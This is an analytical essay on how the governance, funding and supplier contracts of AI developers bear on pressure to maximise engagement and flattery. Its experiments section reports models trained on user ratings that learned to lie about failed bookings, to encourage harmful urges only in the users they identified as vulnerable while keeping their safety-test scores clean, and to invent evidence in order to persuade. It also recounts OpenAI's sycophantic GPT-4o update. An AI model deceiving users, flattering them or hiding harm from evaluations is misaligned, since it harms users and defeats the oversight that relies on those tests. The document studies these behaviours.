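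Under the Delaware statute, directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no personal conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A lawsuit over a board's restraint would therefore probably be hard to win, but so would one against a board that nearly always chooses growth and keeps good records of its reasons.

Because a charity controls OpenAI, the attorneys general can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission, even when every shareholder is satisfied. Anthropic began as a business and has made no comparable agreement with a state. As a result, its trust is less exposed to political pressure, but the public has fewer ways to make the trustees do their job.

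Companies can give up PBC status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, which began as a benefit corporation, had dropped that status by May 2024. Delaware allows a PBC to do this with its board's approval and an ordinary majority of shareholders' votes, unless its charter requires more. OpenAI would also need the Foundation's consent to change its public purpose. At Anthropic, the founders could supply an ordinary majority by themselves, but the board would have to propose the change.

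### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and xAI

Meta has no outside body comparable to OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust. As chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg can stop a product, though the board could in theory overrule or dismiss him. But he holds a majority of the votes and can replace the directors, so his control is more secure than Altman's at OpenAI.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so its leaders can decide on a release only as long as Alphabet supports them. For years after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its leaders negotiated for an independent legal structure similar to a nonprofit's, because they did not think a single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that year.

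DeepMind's failed bid for independence shows that employees can support a mission that doesn't bind the owner. Its leaders could argue for independence, but they had no share class or trust that would let them insist on it, and they depended on Google for money and computing power. Independence would have ended Alphabet's control, but DeepMind would then have had to find its own customers or investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

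xAI no longer has a separate ownership structure to rely on. Former xAI investors who wanted to change how Grok behaves would now have to persuade Musk, who controls its parent, SpaceX.

The table shows who can stop a release at each developer and who can remove those people. It leaves out courts and regulators.

| Developer | Who can stop a release | Who can remove them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The chief executive, the company's board, or the Foundation's safety committee | The company's board can dismiss the chief executive; the Foundation's board can remove company directors and replace the committee's members |
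| Anthropic | The chief executive or the board | The board can dismiss the chief executive; the trust can remove its directors, with a check on one; the founders control the election of the other three |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's management, or Alphabet's management or board | Alphabet can replace DeepMind's management; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control the election of Alphabet's board |
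| Meta | Zuckerberg or the board | Only the board can dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, and he controls its election |
| xAI | Musk or SpaceX's board | Musk's shares elect most of SpaceX's board |

### What the rules mean for engagement

Suppose a product team develops a version of a chatbot that agrees with users more often, including when they are wrong, and daily use rises by 8% in tests. At Meta or xAI, the founder could approve or reject the change without fear that investors would remove him. At Anthropic, management would normally decide. The board could overrule management and would have a legal basis for giving up the extra revenue, but no specific duty to do so.

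At OpenAI, the rules for releasing a more flattering model depend on how the company classifies flattery. If it treats flattery as a safety issue, the directors must ignore the effect on investors and the Foundation's committee can halt the release. If it treats flattery as a matter of style or product quality, the chief executive can approve the release and the directors can consider the extra revenue. A team that wanted the change would therefore have a reason to describe it as a matter of style.

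The agreement with California doesn't mention engagement, daily users or time spent. The nearest provision is a promise to keep taking measures to reduce risks to "teens and others". This could cover a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking all night, but the agreement includes no limit and no way to measure the risk. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI as partially compliant, citing both the steps it had taken to protect minors and a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general alleging that those steps were inadequate.

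OpenAI has made one commitment that bears directly on race pressure. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. The attorneys general required the company to publish the Charter as the principles it will follow. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where Not For Private Gain says it must be to be legally binding. OpenAI has also said little about what would lead it to act on the promise.

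Public reporting could expose a developer that chases usage if the reports covered that behavior. Anthropic's (2026) public benefit report assessed the company's progress under five headings: technical safety, safety practices backed by law, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and the sharing of AI's benefits. None of these is about whether Claude encourages people to use it more than is good for them. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, but the agreement lets the company choose what to measure.

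## How investors and suppliers influence developers without votes

A developer's charter determines who appoints its directors, but investors can still influence those directors by attaching conditions to their funding. OpenAI's investors could not elect any directors in 2024 or 2025, yet some of them refused to commit their full investment unless the company removed the limit on their profits. Anthropic's funders have also set conditions, but the company raised so much in November 2026 that it could do without most of the conditional money for now.

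### The end of OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI said in December 2024 that it wanted to replace its capped-profit structure because investors, though willing to back the company, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" for the large sums involved.

Some OpenAI investors had already used a contract to press for removal of the cap on their returns. In October 2024 they provided $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reuters reported that the money would turn into shares only if OpenAI restructured and removed the cap. If that took longer than two years, the investors could ask for their money back.

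SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, set a tighter deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but the total could drop to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished in late October, about two months early.

Under a hypothetical cap of five times the investment, an investor who put $1 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 would have reached the limit once the company was worth $785 billion, ignoring later share sales. By December 2026, OpenAI had reduced the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that valuation, the stake would be worth about $8 billion without a cap, and the investor would keep the $3 billion that the cap would have sent to the nonprofit. The nonprofit now has a 26% stake instead.

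Removing the cap on returns also let investors profit from OpenAI's growth at any size. Under the cap, an investor who had already earned the maximum would have gained nothing if the company added another hundred million users. Capital-market pressure on OpenAI therefore increased, even though investors gained no power to appoint directors.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019, but it had no rights to technology built after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's board alone decided when that had happened. Under an agreement of October 2025, an independent panel of experts has to confirm the board's decision, and Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032, including those built after artificial general intelligence. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first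 refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, which made it easier for OpenAI to use other suppliers.

| Funder | What it could withhold | Rule that changed in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors in the 2024 round | $6.6 billion, which they could reclaim | OpenAI ended the profit cap and issued conventional shares |
| SoftBank and its partners | Up to $20 billion of a $40 billion round | The same change, before SoftBank's deadline |
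| Microsoft | Its agreement to the restructuring | The board can no longer declare artificial general intelligence on its own |

The investors did not get everything OpenAI had offered them, because the attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep control, but SoftBank still paid its full share. Investors apparently cared more about unlimited returns than about who appointed the directors. This is encouraging for anyone designing an insulated company, but it also means that a developer can keep its controlling body and give up other protections to attract money.

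OpenAI's executives also wanted the restructuring, so the contracts don't prove that investors forced it. Executives who expect to raise money every year have good reason to propose what investors want before anyone threatens to leave. But the deadlines made it expensive for the board to change its mind. By the summer of 2025, keeping the cap could have cost OpenAI $20 billion in new money and exposed it to claims for another $6.6 billion.

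### OpenAI's continuing need for money

OpenAI still depended on investors after the restructuring. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company had $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025 and used up about $8 billion of cash. OpenAI had also told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030, roughly 46 times its 2025 revenue.

New funding again came with conditions. Amazon agreed that month to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but it provided only $15 billion at first and would provide the other $35 billion only if OpenAI met certain conditions. Amazon also sells OpenAI computing power, so it can influence the company as both a funder and a supplier.

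In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a registration document for a share listing, but that "it may be a while" before it lists, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors, but as in Stein's model, the prospect of selling shares gives them a reason to consider how investors will react to slower growth.

### Anthropic's suppliers as shareholders

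Anthropic's funders hold large stakes but hardly any votes. Zinner put Amazon at 14.6% and Google at 13.4% of its stock after the November 2026 listing, not counting the extra shares the banks took up.

Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering, and existing shareholders who sold stock received the rest. The seven buyers in the private sale, who also paid $83 a share, included Microsoft and the chip companies Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees.

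If more people use Claude, these suppliers can earn money by selling Anthropic more computing power, and their shares may also rise in value. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

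Suppliers' power comes from their contracts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the conditions on money that Google and Amazon had promised but not yet paid. The table shows the amounts that remained after the listing.

| Supplier | Further money available | What has to happen first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Up to $10 billion | Anthropic meets conditions in certain computing contracts and targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months |
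| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity |
| AMD | Up to $2.5 billion | Anthropic takes delivery of AMD's chips and puts them to use |

Google's contract makes a proxy metric a condition of funding, because Google can defer the money if Anthropic's revenue falls short of the targets. If Anthropic withdrew a profitable feature because it harmed users and missed a target as a result, Google could defer the funds without a board seat or any view on the feature. Anthropic reported that it had exceeded the targets in the past. Outsiders can't judge how close it came to missing them, because the company redacted the figures in the public version of the contract, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

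Amazon's and AMD's conditions reward the company for taking on more computing power. They add more to the pressure to race than to the pressure to increase engagement, since a developer that slowed its training would reach the milestones later.

Broadcom offers to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to pay rent on chips it leases from Broadcom. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter instead of collecting in cash. At that rate, $1 billion of debt would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Notes issued during a contractual "Breach Period" carry 13% interest, at which the same debt would grow to about $1.90 billion. Anthropic can therefore delay payment in a bad year, but it will owe more later.

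These rights do not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, as Zinner also pointed out. Anthropic has published nothing that shows Google deferring money or Amazon asking for a change to Claude. The stronger evidence of investors changing a developer's rules comes from OpenAI.

### Contracts that assume growth

Anthropic also had about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases with suppliers by early November 2026, almost all for computing power and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity, and it has similar minimums of $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic can end these three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the problem, although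 it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

Anthropic's customers have made no commitments comparable to its own for compute, and most pay for what they use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time. Anthropic told investors that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

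Price competition makes that growth harder. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, though revenue still rose by 47%, to $17.0 billion. Competition for customers creates financial pressure, because if they move to a cheaper or more agreeable model, Anthropic's income falls while its computing bills stay the same.

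The board accepted these obligations. If the directors later wanted to slow down, perhaps to give safety research time to catch up, the company would still owe the minimum payments. A decision to keep pace with rivals in 2026 can therefore limit the board's options in 2030, even if every investor supports slowing down.

SpaceX, an important supplier to Anthropic, also owns its rival xAI. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX on computing capacity that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it. After the initial periods end in early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk could then take computing power away from Anthropic without owning any of its shares.

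Canceling would also hurt SpaceX. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion, came from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg had identified as Anthropic. SpaceX therefore has a strong reason not to carry out such a threat. Google and Amazon have the same reason, since each expects more than $100 billion from Anthropic over the life of its contract.

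### How much cash Anthropic needs

Anthropic's reported losses make it look much shorter of cash than it is. It had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026). About $94.3 billion of that loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar obligations.

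A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender holds a $1 billion note and the shares it can claim triple in value, the note becomes worth about $3 billion to the lender. The company then has to report a $2 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone that money. Anthropic's losses of this kind grew as its prospects looked better to investors.

This makes the accounts easy to misread. Rubio-Licht attributed the third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs, but Anthropic's operations lost only $567 million in that quarter. Operating cash flow, which counts money entering and leaving the business through its ordinary work, is a better guide. It was positive by $6.6 billion over the nine months, excluding spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment.

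Anthropic's bills will be much larger in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, when it has to pay about $70.7 billion under its contracts. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level for four quarters, it would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than it owes under those contracts alone.

Anthropic also has to pay for staff and other expenses. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, including $9.9 billion for computing and infrastructure and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. That leaves roughly $5.66 billion a quarter, or $22.6 billion a year. Adding the contracts gives a total need of about $93.3 billion. This is probably somewhat too high, because employees are paid partly in shares.

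Against this, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line on September 30. The $117 billion it kept from the share sales brings the total to about $263.6 billion. The table shows how much of that total it would use in a year at different levels of revenue. The highest figure comes from Cape Fear Advisors' projection for slowing growth.

| Revenue over the twelve months | Gap to fill | Share of available funds |
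| --- | --- | --- |
| $81.7 billion (growth slows) | $11.6 billion | 4% |
| $67.8 billion (no growth) | $25.5 billion | 10% |
| $54.2 billion (revenue falls by a fifth) | $39.1 billion | 15% |

Anthropic could pay its bills for the year without outside funding even if it lost a fifth of its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that if revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate, it would reach $193.6 billion, more than twice the estimated need.

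Anthropic's finances are tighter over a longer period. About $448 billion of its commitments come due before the end of 2030. If revenue and other costs did not grow, it would take in about $288 billion by then and spend about $544 billion. That would use up nearly all of its funds, with roughly $447 billion still due in later years. If revenue were a fifth lower throughout, Anthropic would run about $50 billion short before 2031.

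About $213.8 billion of the commitments may never come due, because they can be cancelled or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding its own financing. Nearly all of that money would fall due after September 2027, so it hardly affects the first-year figures.

### Employees' shares

Anthropic's stock price matters to the people who build its models. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and $88.91 on the second. An engineer with 5,000 shares would have lost about $41,000 in a day, even though neither the engineer's work nor control of the company had changed.

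If Anthropic's share price keeps falling, rivals can attract its engineers with better offers. To keep them, Anthropic would have to pay more cash or grant more shares, and new shares would leave every existing shareholder with a smaller part of the company. Managers who want to avoid this have a reason to keep the price up, which they might do by bringing a release forward or promising faster growth. Investors can create this pressure without voting or even speaking to the managers.

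Anthropic gives its employees special voting stock that lapses if they join a competitor. But the stock has no claim on profits, so an engineer who leaves for a competitor loses a say in certain decisions but no money. It therefore does little to keep someone whose ordinary shares have lost half their value.

Employees who plan to give their wealth away also care about the share price. A higher price means more money for the charities they choose, and Anthropic matches some of their donations. They could therefore want faster growth for unselfish reasons. But employees who have already sold enough shares to live on can afford to object to a decision they consider dangerous.

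In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to private investors at a valuation of $500 billion. Staff remember that a similar planned sale was at risk when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. That gives them a reason to care what investors think of the company, whether or not it is listed.

There is no direct evidence yet that Anthropic's share price has changed a decision about Claude. Its stock had traded for only about two weeks by early December 2026. To detect an effect, researchers would need internal records, such as discussions of release dates shortly before quarterly results or the targets that determine managers' pay.

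### Reserves that investors cannot take back

The listing may have weakened funders' influence over Anthropic. Before the listing, Google could provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met the revenue targets. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares outright, which reduced the conditional part to $10 billion. AMD likewise paid $2.5 billion without waiting for its milestones. Anthropic now holds this $12.5 billion unconditionally.

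The remaining $10 billion from Google is about 4% of the funds Anthropic can draw on. If protecting users caused the company to miss a revenue target, losing access to that money would be inconvenient but would not force the board to reconsider. Buyers of the public shares have even less power over the company, because they can sell to someone else but can't ask Anthropic to return the $83 a share.

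The cover of Anthropic's prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the company's duties as a public benefit corporation, so investors were warned that short-term results may not come first. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. Shareholders who accepted those terms may react less strongly to a costly safety decision, though the warning does not stop them from selling.

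Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy had supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic could have turned away all of this business and still had positive operating cash flow, even if it had saved nothing on computing power. With its present funds, it could give up the same share of revenue for years.

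New money may also be easier to find than the size of the commitments suggests. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, used Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. If lenders and investors compete to fund a developer, it can refuse those that set unwelcome conditions. But funders could become less generous after a long fall in AI stocks, and a company that waits until its reserves are low will have to accept worse terms.

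Anthropic's board can therefore afford to put safety or users' interests ahead of revenue for at least a year, and probably for several. It could lose that freedom sooner by trying to keep up with rivals than by giving up some revenue. Forgoing 7% of current revenue would cost about $4.7 billion a year, while the capacity from SpaceX alone will cost $37 billion a year at full delivery.

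## Experiments on what happens when models compete for users' approval

Anthropic can afford to give up some revenue for its users' sake, but how much it would have to give up depends on what users reward. Experiments can help isolate the effect of users' approval because they involve no shareholders or foundation. If a model becomes deceptive or flattering when researchers train it to win approval, investors cannot be the cause.

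### Training models to win approval

Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users at no cost. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on these ratings. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. Training made the model more likely to give replies like the approved ones and less likely to give replies like the rejected ones. The updated model then had another round of conversations.

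In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage it.

The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. In a chatbot with 100 million users, 2% would be two million people, but a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two of them.

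All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided how they would rate replies. The experiment therefore shows how training on feedback that rewards harm affects a model, but not how often real people give such feedback.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, added competition. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different biographies each chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the majority's choice. A second also taught it to predict what each person would think of both messages. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

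The table shows the results of the second method. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to one from the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns show the share of messages that another AI model flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for elections and social media).

| Setting | Model | Win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
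| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. In one, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look more alarming by reporting a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods.

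False claims can explain only a small part of the gains. The detector flagged 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches after training. If half of those pitches would have won anyway and the false claims made all of them win, they would have added 1.3 percentage points to the win rate, which actually rose by 5.9 points. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives at most 2.4 of 7.5 points. These limits are approximate because human checks found that the detector missed some false claims. Still, a developer that discarded the flagged messages might have kept most of the gains.

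Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. But the study only asked them which description made them more likely to buy, so they had no chance to discover a false claim and stop trusting the seller.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income, the trained models still won more often. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

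Later work found a much larger effect by rewarding persuasion directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small models act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. The model had three messages in which to convince a simulated juror, and it was supposed to use only the evidence on record. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward was

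juror's final belief in guilt − juror's initial belief in guilt

so raising that belief from 0.1 to 0.9 earned 0.8, whether the evidence was real or invented. With a juror who began at 0.1, the smaller model's average reward rose from 0.49 to 0.86 over 100 training steps. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more when they had to sell houses or give nutrition advice, which they had not practiced.

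Honest logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favor them over fabrication. Some of the fabrication wasn't deliberate, because the models often failed to identify their own invented claims as false.

### Whether people prefer flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how much existing models flatter people and how people respond. The preprint covered 11 models and two experiments with 1,604 participants. The journal version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

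In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a disapproving chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. In another experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not protect them from its influence.

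The comparison probably exaggerates how much people want flattery. The researchers told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people would enjoy that. A developer that wanted to reduce flattery could make its chatbot less harsh than this.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides. Participants with a chatbot talked to it every other day about personal matters.

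People rated the flattering chatbot as more helpful and understanding than the neutral one throughout, and their sense that it understood them grew faster. By the end, they were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. A developer that limits flattery would hope for users to tire of it, and these users did not, though three weeks may be too short for people to notice the effects of bad advice.

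Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, mostly because they found it easy to talk to and felt understood. The other 45.4% chose the neutral or challenging one. A developer that refused to make its chatbot flattering would therefore find it harder to attract users, but plenty of people would still want its product.

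Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people don't want ever more flattery. Their 1,510 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and before some of them consulted either an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more flattering. About 62% of the points raised by the ordinary chatbot supported what the user was already inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more flattering one. Participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that difference could be due to chance.

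People who began with opposite inclinations made more similar decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that they would move further apart. Making the chatbot more flattering removed most of this benefit.

These findings are compatible if people like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. compared a flattering chatbot with less flattering ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of flattery with more. The subject may also matter, since people probably want sympathy about a quarrel with a friend and accuracy about an investment. If people do prefer the current amount, customers would not push developers toward ever more flattery, but they might leave a developer that cut it sharply.

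Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Every model gave users more supporting than opposing points, and the imbalance showed no clear upward trend after 2024. The researchers did not compare companies by ownership, but the tendency appeared under every form of ownership in the sample.

### What an owner can change

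A foundation that lets its company train models on users' approval should expect the same results as any other owner, because training works the same way whoever owns the company. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model lied about bookings because lying earned better ratings, and replacing the company's board would not have changed those ratings.

But an owner can decide not to train on approval, or can change what the company asks users. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people preferred a model's original replies to those of a retrained version when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to consider self-discovery as well, they chose the retrained version more often, though still not by a clear majority. A developer that asked users a month later whether advice had helped them might get different answers from one that asked for a thumbs-up immediately. Waiting would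 make feedback slower and scarcer, which an owner who can be patient can more easily accept.

Giving up approval ratings might not be enough to remove flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of models whose developers had published every stage. The sycophancy appeared mainly before training on human preferences began, while the models were learning to predict text and to imitate example replies. Other evidence is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's data that found people tended to prefer replies that matched their views. It also cites one study that found sycophancy in models before any preference training, and another that could not reproduce that result with OpenAI's models.

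If much of the flattery comes from the example replies, owners have more control than the usual explanation suggests, because developers choose those examples. But they would have to actively remove flattery, not just ignore the ratings.

Safeguards have had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up to three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a board that relied on those scores would have believed the problem was under control.

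Wei and colleagues had more success by combining guidance on acceptable persuasion, a few honest examples and penalties for dishonest tactics. The combination balanced persuasiveness and honesty better than any of the measures alone. Such penalties may mean that a developer's model persuades fewer people, and an insulated owner is freer to accept that.

Developers can also refuse to let customers optimize for approval in sensitive areas. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through its paid service, the company rejected their election data. They found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

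These choices concern how a developer trains its model, and they don't stop customers from leaving for a more flattering rival. The experiments provide little evidence of how many would leave. Participants gave ratings or picked a chatbot for their next conversation, but nobody canceled a subscription or moved a company's work to another supplier. A developer could measure the loss of customers by giving a randomly chosen group a less flattering model for a year and comparing its cancellation rate with that of other customers.

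Such a test would be worthwhile because companies may wrongly assume that harmful behavior is profitable. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI models chose content to sell in a simulated market. When their instructions presented earnings as a matter of survival, they chose harmful content 14.8 percentage points more often, even though agents that behaved ethically earned more. In some markets, though, deception is profitable. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which AI agents bidding for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more work. An owner who doesn't need results this quarter has time to test whether flattery is profitable in the company's own market before copying a rival that uses it.

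## How differently owned developers handled engagement

How AI developers handle engagement has so far followed their sources of revenue more closely than their ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a controlling body with a public mission, but OpenAI set a target for daily users and put ads in ChatGPT, while Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has often chosen more engagement even though no investor can outvote him.

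### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model got through the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its chatbot partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score replies on qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the chatbot's memory and incorporated more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

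Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63, but at 40% the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply scores higher whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot.

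OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to small groups of users and compare how they respond. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that a version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

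The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much, and opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process didn't include a test for it. The company went with good ratings over the impressions of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

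OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once, and one got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Neither account mentions any intervention by OpenAI's nonprofit board or its safety committee, before or after the release. The nonprofit still had full control at the time, and investors' returns were still capped. Investors may have had some indirect influence, since OpenAI was raising up to $40 billion. But OpenAI said it launched the model because users liked it.

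Users' complaints also ended the episode within a few days, so product-market pressure discouraged flattery as well as encouraging it. That pressure was less effective against milder, less obvious flattery, which remained into the summer. OpenAI went back to its March version, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

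OpenAI responded with a new rule that model behavior problems can block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and said it needed to treat such problems "like we do other safety risks". If the company still takes that view, the Foundation's safety committee could stop another release like HH. But OpenAI wrote this five months before its agreement with the attorneys general, and it has not publicly confirmed that the committee's authority covers flattery.

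### Safeguards and a target for daily users

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that measuring usage was controversial at OpenAI when he began in early 2023, because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. The same nonprofit controlled OpenAI throughout, so a change of ownership cannot explain the shift. More likely causes are ChatGPT's sudden success and the thousands of people OpenAI then hired, many of them from large technology companies that depend on engagement.

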